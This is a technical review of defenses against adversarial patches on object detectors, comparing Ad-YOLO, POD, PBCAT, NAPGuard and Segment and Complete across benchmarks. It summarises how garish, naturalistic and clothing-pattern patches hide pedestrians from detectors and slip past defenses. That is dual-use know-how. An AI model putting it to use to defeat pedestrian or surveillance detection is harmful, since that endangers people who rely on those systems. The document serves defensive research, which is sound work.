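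When APRICOT's patches made undefended detectors report an object other than the intended one, "kite" was one of the most common labels, probably because kites and patches are both brightly colored. The detectors also tended to mistake round patches for umbrellas and square ones for televisions or books. A patch detector most needs to distinguish patches from these objects, and COCO has labels for all of them.

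The table allows a rough check on this explanation. If no false alarm outscored a real patch, AP would equal recall, so the difference between them is a measure of the harm from false alarms. For the noise-trained detectors, the difference is 26.4 points with patch-only training and 4.3 points with joint training, so joint training did reduce that harm. But recall also rose from 74.2% to 97.9%, which accounts for about half of the gain in AP. The patch-only detector may have missed more patches because fine-tuning on a single class erased some of what the network had learned from COCO, but the experiment doesn't test this.

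All of these AP figures come from photographs that contain a patch. Almost no surveillance camera images would contain one, so in most of them any patch detection would be a false alarm. A patch AP of 94% on APRICOT is therefore little indication of how often the detector would raise false alarms on an ordinary street.

### The class or the images?

Detecting a patch doesn't help a self-driving car avoid the pedestrian behind it unless the system also detects the pedestrian. APRICOT can't be used to test whether a patch class helps with that. Its patches make detectors report objects that aren't there instead of hiding real ones, and its photographs have no labels for ordinary objects, so person AP can't be computed.

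The evidence that a patch class helps a detector keep finding people under attack comes mainly from Ad-YOLO's white-box test. But Ad-YOLO was also trained on photographs of people wearing patches, with those people labelled, and this training might have produced the improvement without the class.

Ji and colleagues had the basis for a test in M1 to M3, the retrained YOLOv2 models without a patch class. They attacked each model with new patches made specifically against it.

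| Model | Patches in its training images | Patch class | Person AP under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 (YOLOv2) | none | no | 33.93% |
| M1 | made against M0 | no | 58.62% |
| M2 | made against M1, perhaps also M0 | no | 56.38% |
| M3 | made against M2, perhaps also earlier models | no | 61.65% |
| Ad-YOLO | 160 patches, made against M0, M1, M2 and M3 | yes | 80.31% |

All five models had a person AP between 86% and 89% without an attack, so none gave up much clean accuracy for robustness. In three of them, adding patched photographs to the training data was enough to raise person AP under attack by 22 to 28 points. Ad-YOLO scored nearly 19 points higher than the best of those three, a gain that Ji and colleagues credit to their method.

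Ad-YOLO also had better training patches, including some made against M3 that M3 had not trained on. The text doesn't specify whether M2 and M3 trained on patches from earlier rounds or only on the newest ones. No model was trained on the same 160 patches without the patch label, so the 19-point difference could come from the added class, the better patches, or both.

There is good reason to think the choice of patches matters. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2026) repeated the cycle of attacking and retraining for five rounds on YOLOv10, a much newer detector, without a patch class. The study compared adding one new patch per round with adding three, and training on only the newest patches with keeping all the earlier ones.

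When Bayer and colleagues retrained a detector on three new patches per round and no old ones, each model coped with the patches from its own round, but the next model partly forgot them and did worse against them. Keeping the earlier patches in retraining removed this weakness. Bayer and colleagues still conclude that adversarial training alone does not harden a detector efficiently. Ad-YOLO used more patches than that experiment and took them from every round, the arrangement that had worked best there. Zheng and colleagues report that their set of 94 kinds of patch, from 13 attack methods, trains better defenses than earlier, less varied sets.

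One more training run would have distinguished the two explanations. It would use the same images as Ad-YOLO, with all 160 patches pasted in and the people labelled, but no boxes for the patches. Each detector would then be attacked with several new white-box patches, optimized from different random starts. If the model without the class also reached about 80%, the class would flag patches but not make person detection more robust. If it stayed near 60%, the class would account for most of the gap. M2 scored below M1 despite an extra round of training, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little, so it would be worth training each version several times.

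### The same question in infrared

*Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection* (Strack, Waseda and colleagues, 2023) proposes patch-based occlusion-aware detection (POD), a defense that doesn't require any attacks during training. POD pastes a random number of patches onto each infrared training image, with random sizes, angles and positions. A patch can be a black square, a square cut from the image with its brightness inverted, or uniform noise. The detector, a YOLOv5, learns two classes, "human" and "patch". Its loss gives the human class a weight of 0.9 and the patch class 0.1, so that finding people stays the priority.

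Strack and colleagues trained POD with and without the patch class, and did the same with Adv-POD, a variant that pastes in adversarial patches generated during training with the method of Thys and colleagues. They then measured person AP with several kinds of patch in the test images. AdvPatch is the attack by Thys and colleagues, applied digitally. Its texture is too fine to build from hot and cold materials, so it serves as a deliberately hard test. HotCold Block is a real infrared attack, a simple nine-cell pattern that a person can wear as warming and cooling pastes.

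| Training patches | Patch class | No patch | Random noise | AdvPatch | HotCold Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 92.0% | 64.4% | 20.7% | 36.2% |
| random | no | 91.9% | 84.1% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| random | yes | 93.6% | 80.8% | 79.0% | 76.4% |
| adversarial | no | 92.6% | 87.4% | 81.3% | 78.8% |
| adversarial | yes | 94.0% | 81.6% | 76.4% | 74.3% |

Among detectors trained on random patches, adding the patch class raised person AP by 28 points against AdvPatch and by more than 10 against HotCold Block. Among those trained on adversarial patches, the detectors without the class scored about 5 points higher against both attacks. This 5-point difference may be chance, since the standard deviation over five training runs was up to 6 points. Strack and colleagues write that the patch class is necessary for defending against AdvPatch, but this is true only of the detectors trained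 on random patches, and the detector that did best against AdvPatch had no patch class.

The patch label and the adversarial attack plausibly both teach the network about the patch's texture. A random patch only covers part of a body, so without a label the network can simply learn that bodies are sometimes partly covered, and training puts little pressure on it to learn the texture. Adding the label forces it to learn the texture too. An adversarial patch creates that pressure even without a label, because the network misses the person unless it learns to deal with the pattern.

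Strack and colleagues' results fit this reading. They trained detectors with the patch class on one patch type at a time. Against AdvPatch, training on black squares gave a person AP of only 41.1%, while inverted squares gave 78.0% and noise gave 77.5%. Black squares have edges and a shape but no texture, so the network can't learn about texture from them. Similarly, in APRICOT, training on noise worked nearly as well as training on real attacks.

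Strack and colleagues attribute the patch class's weaker performance in Adv-POD to overfitting. Adv-POD trains for 50 epochs and makes a new patch only every 15, starting from the fifth. The detector therefore sees only three or four different patches, and a class trained to localize them may learn little beyond those few patterns. The result is hard to extend to Ad-YOLO, which had 160 patches. POD's test set is also small, with 154 people in 84 images.

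The patch class didn't help against another attack, which optimizes a patch's shape and position separately for each image. The undefended detector scored 50.1%, and all four trained versions scored between 90.9% and 93.5%. The versions with the class scored slightly lower than those without it.

It is also unclear how hard the AdvPatch test was, because Strack and colleagues do not say whether they optimized a new patch against each detector or used one patch for all of them. If they used one, the 28-point gain from the patch class measures resistance to a patch made for a different model, which is weaker protection than resistance to a white-box attack.

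### A patch can give away the person behind it

POD's patches can be placed anywhere in the image. Strack and colleagues chose this partly because Ad-YOLO's training patches are at the center of the person, which they think prepares a detector poorly for patches placed elsewhere.

Fixed placement could also inflate person AP. If every training patch sits at the same spot on a person and grows in proportion to the person's box, its position and size reveal the box. The network can then find the patch and draw a person-shaped box around it without detecting the person. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this information leakage in *PBCAT*, and they place their training patches at random positions within each object's box to avoid it. Bayer and colleagues warn that if too many people in the training images wear patches, the detector comes to treat the patch as part of a person and reports people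 who aren't there. They therefore put a patch on only a quarter of the labelled people.

Ji and colleagues put patches only on people, so some of the 80.31% might be people whom Ad-YOLO inferred from the patch. That would be harmless, and might even help, as long as patches appear only on people. But then anyone could make the detector report a nonexistent pedestrian by taping a hiding patch to a wall. An easy check is to paste the patches onto empty backgrounds and count the "person" boxes. Bayer and colleagues did something similar in their evaluation. They also pasted the test patch at random places in some of the images, so a detector that mistakes patches for people loses AP. Ad_YOLO+ needs the same check because its training centers every patch on its object.

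### Patches that change during training

Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse, in *Defending Object Detection Networks Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, object that what Braunegg and colleagues did "is not true adversarial training", because they created their patches in advance and never updated them. In true adversarial training, the attack adapts to the detector's current weights throughout training. The objection also applies to the final training of Ad-YOLO, since none of the patches used was made against Ad-YOLO itself.

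Gittings and colleagues trained their detectors without a patch class. A second network, the generator, takes a random vector and a target class and produces a patch meant to make the detector report that class. Training alternates between improving the generator and improving the detector, which is trained to report only the ordinary objects in the image. The detector thus learns to ignore patches, whereas APRICOT's joint detector learns to report them.

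The defense helped much more against patches made for the original detector than against patches made for the defended one. On Faster R-CNN with its smaller backbone (the part of the network that extracts image features), patches made against the original detector cut its mAP to 3.86%, while the defended version scored 33.06% with the same patches. The defended version scored 36.39% with a patch of plain noise, so most of the remaining loss came from covering part of the image. When Gittings and colleagues made new patches directly against the defended detector, its mAP fell to 5.63%. None of their defended networks reached 20% under either of their white-box attacks. They suspect that the generator did not produce enough different attacks during training.

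Their objection is correct as a matter of definition, but updating the patches is clearly not enough, because the generator's patches changed throughout training and the finished detector was still weak against a new patch. Variety among the patches seems to matter at least as much as updating them, as it did for Bayer and colleagues.

### PBCAT

Patch-based composite adversarial training (PBCAT) is a more successful recent method that doesn't use a patch class. Li and colleagues start with a backbone already adversarially trained on a large set of classification images, then train the detector on COCO.

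1. Choose a square at a random place inside an object's box, for about half of the objects in the image. The side of the square is about 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the square into 64 tiles. Compute how strongly each tile affects the detector's loss, and keep the 32 tiles with the strongest effect.
3. Change the pixels in those tiles to increase the loss, by up to a quarter of the full brightness range.
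4. Add a faint adversarial noise over the whole image, of at most 4 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel.
5. Update the detector's weights and the attack together from a single pass through the network, and reuse each batch of images eight times.

The last step makes the method computationally practical. Earlier methods that search for the best place to put a patch repeat the search for every object. This is manageable in classification, with one object per image, but requires a lot of computation in detection.

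The faint noise in step 4 improved robustness more than the patches did. Li and colleagues attacked their Faster R-CNN detectors with AdvPatch and measured person AP at IoU 0.5 on the Inria photographs. Training with square patches alone gave 35.4%, slightly below the 37.3% of an undefended detector. Adding the faint noise raised AP to 72.8%, and selecting the most sensitive tiles raised it to 77.6%. A detector trained on faint noise without patches reached 56.1%.

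Surprisingly, training on patches alone did nothing for Li and colleagues' detectors, although it gave Ji and colleagues' models more than 20 points. Part of the reason may be that Li and colleagues' training patches could change each pixel only by a limited amount, while the test patch could take any color. The two studies also used different detectors and training data. The result shows that putting patches in the training images does not reliably protect people.

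Li and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO. They also attacked all the detectors with two kinds of adversarial clothing, whose patterns cover most of the body. AdvTexture repeats a pattern across the whole outfit, and AdvCaT looks like camouflage.

| Faster R-CNN version | No attack (Inria) | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ad-YOLO, rebuilt | 90.0% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
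| faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Ad-YOLO's advantage over an undefended detector was 46 points in the original paper but less than two in Li and colleagues' evaluation. The comparison is too indirect to show that the patch class is worthless for protecting people. Ji and colleagues had not released their code, so Li and colleagues rebuilt Ad-YOLO from the published description and used Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv2. The rebuilt version lost 6 points of person AP on clean photographs, while the original lost just over 1, so the two probably differ in ways that matter. Li and colleagues state that they attacked every defense adaptively, but they do not describe the attack they used on Ad-YOLO.

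The clothing results are easier to interpret because Ad-YOLO learned to recognize a small square on a person's chest, and an outfit covered in a pattern has no such square. PBCAT was not trained on clothing either, but it kept more than half of its AP.

PBCAT's gains also vary with the detector. Against AdvPatch, it raised person AP from 2.4% to 56.3% on DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, but only from 53.9% to 58.0% on FCOS, a one-stage detector. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because PBCAT needs an adversarially trained backbone, and they had none for YOLO's custom networks. They believe the method would also work on YOLO but haven't shown it.

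A PBCAT detector finds people but does not report patches. It could be trained to do so, because the training program places each patch and could also label it, as Ji and colleagues' program did. Training PBCAT with and without those labels, on the same detector and under the same attack, would measure what the patch class adds to a detector that already resists patches.

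## Does the detector recognize patches unlike those it was trained on?

Ji and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO only on patches from the attack that had produced its training patches. Attackers can use many other methods, some of which now make patches that look like an ordinary picture of a dog. Zheng and colleagues tested Ad-YOLO and ten other defenses on a much wider range of patches, including these.

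### Ninety-four patches

Their benchmark combines the 11 defenses with 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. They built a dataset for it, APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation), with 94 patches. A program pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from the test sets of Inria and COCO, giving 94,000 images of 416 × 416 pixels. It put a copy of each hiding patch on every labelled person and recorded each copy's position as a label.

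The 94 patches have limited variety. Eight attacks, each run against all 11 detectors, produced 88 of them, and five of the eight attacks are variants of two methods. Each patch is a white-box attack on one undefended detector, so the main tests include no adaptive attacks.

Zheng and colleagues turned Ad-YOLO's patch boxes into a mask, filled in the masked pixels, and ran the attacked detector on the result. Ji and colleagues had intended Ad-YOLO to detect objects and patches together. Zheng and colleagues' procedure treats all the defenses alike, but it ignores Ad-YOLO's own ability to find people who wear patches, so the benchmark measures how well the patch class locates patches to be masked for another detector.

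Zheng and colleagues report detailed results for five attacks. AdvPatch is the objectness attack by Thys and colleagues. T-SEA randomly varies the images, the detector and the patch during optimization so that the patch also works on other detectors. TC-EGA, a version of AdvTexture, produces a texture that can cover an area of any size. GNAP and DM-NAP make naturalistic patches.

GNAP relies on a generative adversarial network, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into a realistic image. The attacker keeps this generator $G$ fixed and searches for the best $z$, where AdvPatch would search for the best pixels:

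$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D},\, t\sim T}\big[\, J(A(G(z), x, t), y)\,\big]$$

The patch is $G(z^*)$. Every candidate looks fairly natural because the generator has learned to produce natural images. DM-NAP adjusts the internal representation of an image in a diffusion model, which builds images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, argues that diffusion models give better and more varied patches than generative adversarial networks. Zheng and colleagues used a patch showing a dog for GNAP and one showing a Pomeranian for DM-NAP.

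| Attack | Appearance | Person AP, no defense | Person AP with Ad-YOLO | Overlap of Ad-YOLO's masks with the patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | garish | 33.89% | 57.34% | 17.85% |
| T-SEA | garish | 36.57% | 56.30% | 22.39% |
| TC-EGA | garish | 44.41% | 64.32% | 35.90% |
| GNAP | dog | 73.48% | 75.48% | 4.61% |
| DM-NAP | dog | 71.23% | 72.16% | 1.84% |

The last column is the IoU between the masks and the true patches, computed over all images together. Ad-YOLO raised person AP by 20 to 23 points against the garish patches, but by only 2.0 and 0.9 points against the dog patches, which its masks barely overlapped.

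Ad-YOLO also did poorly against AdvPatch, even though all of its training patches came from that attack. Its masks overlapped the patches by less than 18%, whereas Ji and colleagues measured a patch AP of 83.91%. These are different measures, and Zheng and colleagues do not explain how they obtained their copy of Ad-YOLO, so some of the shortfall may come from a reimplementation. But most of the AdvPatch patches in APDE target detectors other than YOLOv2. The result fits the suspicion that Ji and colleagues' held-out patches were too similar to the training patches to test generalization.

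### The cost of looking natural

The dog-like patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, hide a person much less well than the garish AdvPatch. Without a patch, the 11 undefended detectors have an average person AP of 92.70%. GNAP and DM-NAP lower this by about 20 points, and AdvPatch lowers it by almost 60. Against this version of Ad-YOLO, an attacker would do better with AdvPatch, which leaves person AP at 57.34% even though the defense detects some of the patches, than with a dog-like patch that the defense almost never detects.

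The constraint explains much of this weakness. AdvPatch can use any arrangement of colors, while GNAP is limited to images its generator can produce. *AdvSerial* (2026), which presents a newer attack on pedestrian detectors, also finds that naturalistic designs often become weaker as they become stealthier.

This trade-off is smaller when the attacker doesn't know which detector is in use. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared patches optimized against YOLOv2 on eight detectors. The naturalistic patch did more damage than AdvPatch on all eight. On Faster R-CNN, for example, it lowered mAP to 65.01%, compared with 74.70% for AdvPatch. T-SEA was much stronger than both, at 53.39%. So a naturalistic patch may be a reasonable choice against an unknown detector, though a garish patch designed to transfer is better still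 if no defense is in place to detect it.

### NAPGuard

Wu, Wang and colleagues built *NAPGuard* (2024) specifically to detect naturalistic patches. It is a YOLOv5 with a single class, "patch", so a system that also needs to detect people has to run it alongside an ordinary detector.

The researchers trained the detector on their own dataset, GAP, which has 9,266 images and 25 patches from eight attacks. Fifteen of the patches are naturalistic. The training set has 5,617 images, and the test set has the other 3,649.

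NAPGuard adds one component to training and another to inference, when the finished detector runs on new images. Both rely on the difference between high frequencies, the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next, and low frequencies, the broad areas of light and color. Wu and colleagues assume that the harmful part of a patch lies mainly in its high frequencies. They observe that a naturalistic patch is hard to pick out because its fine detail is similar to that of its surroundings.

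During training, NAPGuard therefore sees each image twice, once as it is and once sharpened:

$$G(x) = x - \nabla^2 x$$

Here $G$ is the sharpening step and has nothing to do with the image generator above. The Laplacian $\nabla^2$ measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbors, so subtracting it exaggerates fine detail everywhere, in the patch and around it. The total loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_d + \alpha\,L_a + \beta\,L_p$$

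with $\alpha = 0.4$ and $\beta = 10$. $L_d$ is the usual detection loss on the original image, and $L_a$ is the same loss on the sharpened one. $L_p$ is the mean squared difference between the features that the network extracts from the two. Minimizing it pushes the network to see the same features in both versions, so it cannot rely on a patch having more fine detail than the area around it.

At inference, NAPGuard slightly blurs the parts of the image that should contain natural features, to make the patch stand out. To find these parts, it removes the high frequencies from a copy of the image and selects the pixels that exceed the copy's mean by more than two standard deviations. It then blurs the original at those places. In effect, this selects the brightest broad areas, which are only loosely related to natural features.

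The blurring contributes very little. Alone, it raised patch AP on naturalistic patches by 1.14 points on average, while the training component alone raised AP by 38.01. Wu and colleagues compared NAPGuard with a plain one-class YOLOv5 trained on GAP, and with a version of Ad-YOLO that they built from YOLOv5 and trained on GAP with added labels for the ordinary objects.

| Patches in the test images | Plain one-class detector | Ad-YOLO, rebuilt | NAPGuard |
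|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 99.42% | 94.79% | 98.37% |
| AdvPatch | 87.83% | 47.69% | 96.95% |
| AdvTexture | 69.51% | 77.03% | 94.20% |
| AdvCloak (clothing) | 59.94% | 10.29% | 92.24% |
| AdvTshirt (clothing) | 42.07% | 35.89% | 69.53% |
| GNAP (naturalistic) | 68.00% | 34.04% | 88.27% |
| DM-NAP (naturalistic) | 54.48% | 40.51% | 98.66% |
| LAP (naturalistic) | 36.23% | 17.74% | 86.07% |
| all together | 76.84% | 54.88% | 92.24% |

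These are patch APs at IoU 0.5. The 60.24-point improvement on naturalistic patches in the abstract is NAPGuard's lead over Ad-YOLO. Its lead over the plain one-class detector is 38.10 points, which is a fairer measure of what the two components add.

The plain detector beat Ad-YOLO on seven of the eight patch types, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the ordinary classes distracting Ad-YOLO from the patches. Braunegg and colleagues had found the opposite in APRICOT, perhaps because their network could already detect the COCO classes, while GAP has only 5,617 training images for learning both patches and ordinary objects. Whether joint training helps the patch class probably depends on how well the detector can detect the other classes.

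NAPGuard's scores on GAP did not carry over to APDE, which contains new patches from many of the same attacks.

| Attack | Person AP, no defense | Person AP with NAPGuard | Overlap of NAPGuard's masks with the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | 33.89% | 74.36% | 65.18% |
| T-SEA | 36.57% | 79.21% | 77.18% |
| TC-EGA | 44.41% | 68.20% | 49.23% |
| GNAP | 73.48% | 81.26% | 10.59% |
| DM-NAP | 71.23% | 74.01% | 35.01% |

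NAPGuard was far better than Ad-YOLO against garish patches. But while it detected DM-NAP patches with an AP of 98.66% on GAP, its masks overlapped them by only 35% on APDE and improved person AP by less than 3 points. It seems to have learned the particular pictures in GAP better than naturalistic patches in general. The APDE test may even have been a little easy for NAPGuard, because GAP and APDE both take photographs from the Inria and COCO test sets and may share some of them.

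### Why detectors miss naturalistic patches

Before NAPGuard, *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) used the fine detail (high-frequency content) of an image to separate attacked images from clean ones. It also reported nearly natural examples that evaded detection.

Wu and colleagues support their account by comparing frequency distributions. They found that images with GNAP patches resemble clean images in their high frequencies, unlike images with AdvPatch patches. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with five attacks and found little difference in high frequencies between the naturalistic patches and the garish ones. They conclude that naturalistic patches escape detection because they come from a different data distribution than the patches a defense has learned.

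Their evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how much two collections of images differ. Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into a vector of features. The FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these vectors in the two collections:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

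Two identical collections have an FID of 0, and a larger FID means they differ more. The table gives the distance from AdvPatch because Ad-YOLO trained only on patches of that kind. DDETR is a transformer-based detector.

| FID between AdvPatch and ... | Patches made against Faster R-CNN | Patches made against DDETR | Patches made against YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 56.59 | 61.36 | 62.96 |
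| TC-EGA | 67.86 | 77.03 | 142.21 |
| GNAP | 148.76 | 120.03 | 96.71 |
| DM-NAP | 151.51 | 107.69 | 195.66 |

For Faster R-CNN and DDETR, the garish patches are close to each other and the dog patches are further away. For YOLOv2, however, the garish TC-EGA patch is further from AdvPatch than the GNAP dog patch is. Zheng and colleagues report that this TC-EGA patch also evades both NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. With NAPGuard running before YOLOv2, person AP was 68.44% against AdvPatch, 55.92% against DM-NAP and 47.48% against TC-EGA.

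This exception is the best evidence for their explanation. The TC-EGA patch does not look natural, so unfamiliarity explains better than naturalness why defenses miss it. But it is a single patch, and its low figure may partly reflect a stronger attack.

The FID results also count against the common explanation that naturalistic patches evade detection because they match the data object detectors learn from, as *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, 2023) claims. If that were true, naturalistic patches should be closer to clean images than garish patches are. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the FID from clean images was 155.54 for DM-NAP and 158.93 for GNAP, both naturalistic, compared with 91.39 for the garish AdvPatch. For DDETR, all five attacks were about equally far from clean images. Zheng and colleagues do not make clear which images they put in each collection, so these distances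 are only a rough guide.

NAPGuard's own results also fit the frequency theory poorly. If its training component worked by dealing with the fine detail of naturalistic patches, it should have helped mainly with those, but it also raised patch AP by 31 points on AdvCloak and 24 points on AdvTshirt, neither of which is naturalistic. Training on two versions of every image may instead make a detector less dependent on the exact appearance of its training patches.

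The two explanations are compatible, because fine detail can be part of what makes a patch unfamiliar. The "data distribution" explanation also nearly restates the problem, since an FID doesn't identify the features that a detector failed to recognize. But that explanation does suggest a remedy, training on more kinds of patch.

### Training on more kinds of patch

Zheng and colleagues retrained Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and SAC on APDE. SAC is a segmentation model, which decides for each pixel whether it belongs to a patch. They kept two attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training set. Both were designed to be printed on clothes, and their optimization simulates how cloth bends, but in the benchmark a program pastes them into photographs like any other patch.

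| Attack | In the new training set? | Ad-YOLO, before → after | NAPGuard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | yes | 65.54% → 72.07% | 78.45% → 85.10% |
| T-SEA | yes | 66.61% → 72.47% | 83.61% → 86.31% |
| TC-EGA | yes | 63.49% → 70.91% | 68.51% → 85.30% |
| GNAP | yes | 72.94% → 78.52% | 78.96% → 85.42% |
| DM-NAP | yes | 69.26% → 76.83% | 71.37% → 85.71% |
| AdvCloak | no | 18.29% → 22.36% | 52.21% → 73.16% |
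| AdvTshirt | no | 8.19% → 37.53% | 50.21% → 70.89% |

The figures are person AP after the defense. The "before" values differ from those in the benchmark's earlier results, so they can be compared only within this table.

After retraining, NAPGuard did about as well against the two dog patches as against the garish ones, so naturalistic patches are not inherently hard to detect, at least for a detector that has seen similar ones. The test images for the five attacks in the training set probably contain the same patches on different photographs. The five rows therefore show that a detector can learn a wider range of patches, but they are little evidence of how it handles new ones.

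The main test is the two clothing attacks, AdvTshirt and AdvCloak. NAPGuard improved by about 21 points on each. Ad-YOLO gained 29 points on AdvTshirt but only 4 on AdvCloak, and still failed against both. SAC, trained on the same patches, went from 4.17% to 71.29% on AdvCloak. The data was good enough for SAC, so something about Ad-YOLO itself must have limited what it could learn, perhaps its old network or its need to learn the ordinary classes too.

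Zheng and colleagues report an average gain of 15.09 points from APDE across three defenses and seven attacks. SAC's gain on AdvCloak alone contributes more than 3 of those points, and Ad-YOLO's average gain was 9.5 points. The evidence on unseen patches is also limited despite the number of images, because APDE contains only two AdvCloak patches and one AdvTshirt patch.

More training data does not always help. When Zheng and colleagues retrained NAPGuard on the small set of appearing patches in APRICOT, its person AP fell from 52.21% to 43.85% on AdvCloak and from 50.21% to 41.27% on AdvTshirt. Retraining Ad-YOLO on GAP gave 21.04% on AdvCloak, almost as much as retraining it on APDE, which is ten times larger.

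Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found that variety in the training patches seems to matter most when there is very little of it. They trained classifiers to decide whether an image contains a patch, without locating it. They trained each classifier on clean images and images with one particular patch, then tested it on nine other patches. The best classifier was about 99% accurate on the patch from training. On the other nine, the best average accuracy was 79.90% for COCO images and 76.90% for ImageNet images. Kumar and Agarwal warn that near-perfect results on familiar patches give "a false sense of security".

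Their results also show that performance on familiar patches is a poor basis for choosing a defense. AdaBoost did best on familiar patches but was among the methods that lost the most accuracy on new ones. Accuracy also varied with the training patch. For the best combination of features and classifier, average accuracy on new patches in COCO images ranged from 73% to 86%. These experiments used whole images and a single training patch, so they don't show how much accuracy Ad-YOLO or NAPGuard would lose on new patches.

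### Other shapes

Most training patches are square, and detectors like Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard can only draw rectangular boxes. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested the defenses on patches of other shapes. They concluded that NAPGuard does worse on irregular patches because both its training patches and its boxes are rectangular.

| Patch | Shape | Person AP with Ad-YOLO | Person AP with NAPGuard |
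|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | square | 67.21% | 78.54% |
| AdvSticker | circle | 61.35% | 75.49% |
| UPC | dog silhouette | 69.38% | 74.09% |
| LAP | cartoon figure | 64.54% | 77.36% |
| AdvCloak | rectangle | 18.29% | 52.21% |

Their own numbers barely support this conclusion. NAPGuard lost between 1 and 4.5 points on the irregular shapes, and Ad-YOLO did slightly better on the dog silhouette than on the square. Both did by far their worst on a rectangle. A box can also cover an irregular patch completely, though it then covers some of the person as well.

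The comparison can't isolate the effect of shape, because each shape comes from a different attack. Zheng and colleagues also do not report person AP without a defense for these patches. They optimized the round patch to make a detector detect a person, so it may not have hidden anyone well. A proper test would cut the same pattern into different shapes.

### Patterns that cover the whole body

Clothing with a pattern all over it is harder to deal with than an irregular patch. NAPGuard detected AdvTexture patches on GAP with an AP of 94.20%. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested NAPGuard on the same kind of texture in the physical world, where it raised Faster R-CNN's AP only from 0.23% to 12.96%. Against AdvCaT, a camouflage-like clothing pattern, AP fell from 5.94% to 4.62%.

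NAPGuard may have failed to find the textures, or it may have found them and covered most of the person. Either way, at least one defense can handle these textures. Jedi looks for regions with unusually high entropy (a measure of how unpredictable the pixels are) and reconstructs them from their surroundings. It reached 80.36% on AdvTexture and 92.85% on AdvCaT in the same test.

### Small patches

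Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses also locate small patches less accurately than large ones, although person AP is lower with large patches because they do more damage. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, the overlap between predicted and true patch regions was higher when computed over all pixels together, where large patches count more, than when averaged per image.

Cao and colleagues studied the problem on photographs taken from cars. Pedestrians in these photographs are often small, and the images are at least 1,200 pixels on their longer side, compared with around 600 in the datasets that most patch research uses. The researchers placed patches from their own attack on the pedestrians and measured how well NAPGuard detected the patches.

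| Images | Patch AP at IoU 0.5 | Patch AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inria | 99.46% | 76.64% |
| KITTI (driving) | 58.15% | 20.95% |
| BDD100K (driving) | 50.91% | 18.93% |
| A2D2 (driving) | 49.73% | 18.87% |
| nuImages (driving) | 42.92% | 13.90% |

NAPGuard had never trained on this attack, although the attack builds on T-SEA, which GAP includes. It found the patches almost perfectly in Inria photographs, but on the driving images it often drew boxes that were too small or missed the patch altogether, Cao and colleagues report. The pattern was therefore not the problem. Cao and colleagues blame the size of the patches, and resolution could explain much of this. If the software shrinks a 1,920-pixel-wide A2D2 image to the 416 pixels that NAPGuard trained on, a 40-pixel-wide patch shrinks to less than 9 pixels. Street scenes also differ from NAPGuard's training photographs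 in other ways, and Cao and colleagues did not separate these effects. Training on small patches, or running the detector on enlarged sections of the image, would test their explanation.

The undetected patches may be too small to hide anyone, which would make them harmless. Cao and colleagues measured the share of images in which at least one person had no overlapping detection. With their patches and no defense, this share was 38% to 60% on the four driving datasets and 23% on Inria. Random noise patches reached about 16% to 23% in a separate comparison, so Cao and colleagues' patches do seem to hide pedestrians in driving images. But the measure counts an image even if only one distant pedestrian disappears, and the results are not broken down by patch size, so the people who disappeared may not be the ones whose patches NAPGuard missed.

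## What should a system do once a patch has been reported?

Once a detector has reported a patch, the system can keep the "person" box that the same network still produces, erase the flagged region and run a detector on the result, or raise an alarm and leave the decision to someone else. A patch detector that works well for one of these responses can work badly for another.

### Keeping the person's box

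Ji and colleagues designed Ad-YOLO to report a patch without acting on that region, so mistaking a garish T-shirt for a patch does no harm. Its "person" box doesn't depend on its "patch" box, so a loose or missing patch box doesn't change a count of people. The patch report is a by-product that can alert the operator to an attack.

The drawback is that the patch stays in the image, so the network itself has to be robust to it. Because detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence, a patch can also disturb the detection of things some distance from the wearer, as Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) point out in *Segment and Complete*. An operator who chooses this response also has to replace the existing detector with one trained on patches.

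### Erasing the patch with Segment and Complete

Erasing the patch removes its influence on the whole image, provided the mask covers the entire patch. The detector then has to recognize a person with a blank rectangle on the chest, which is usually much easier than recognizing one wearing the patch. Segment and Complete (SAC), by Liu and colleagues, works with a detector that was never trained on patches. It builds the mask with a segmentation network and then corrects the mask's shape.

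The segmentation network, a U-Net, outputs for each pixel a probability that the pixel belongs to a patch, and pixels above 0.5 form the initial mask. Liu and colleagues first trained it on 50,000 images containing patches of 100 × 100 pixels, which they had made by attacking an object detector. They then used what they call self-adversarial training. In each step, they optimized a new patch to increase the segmenter's own error:

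$$\hat{\delta} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; L_{BCE}\big(S_\theta(A(\delta, x, l)),\, M\big)$$

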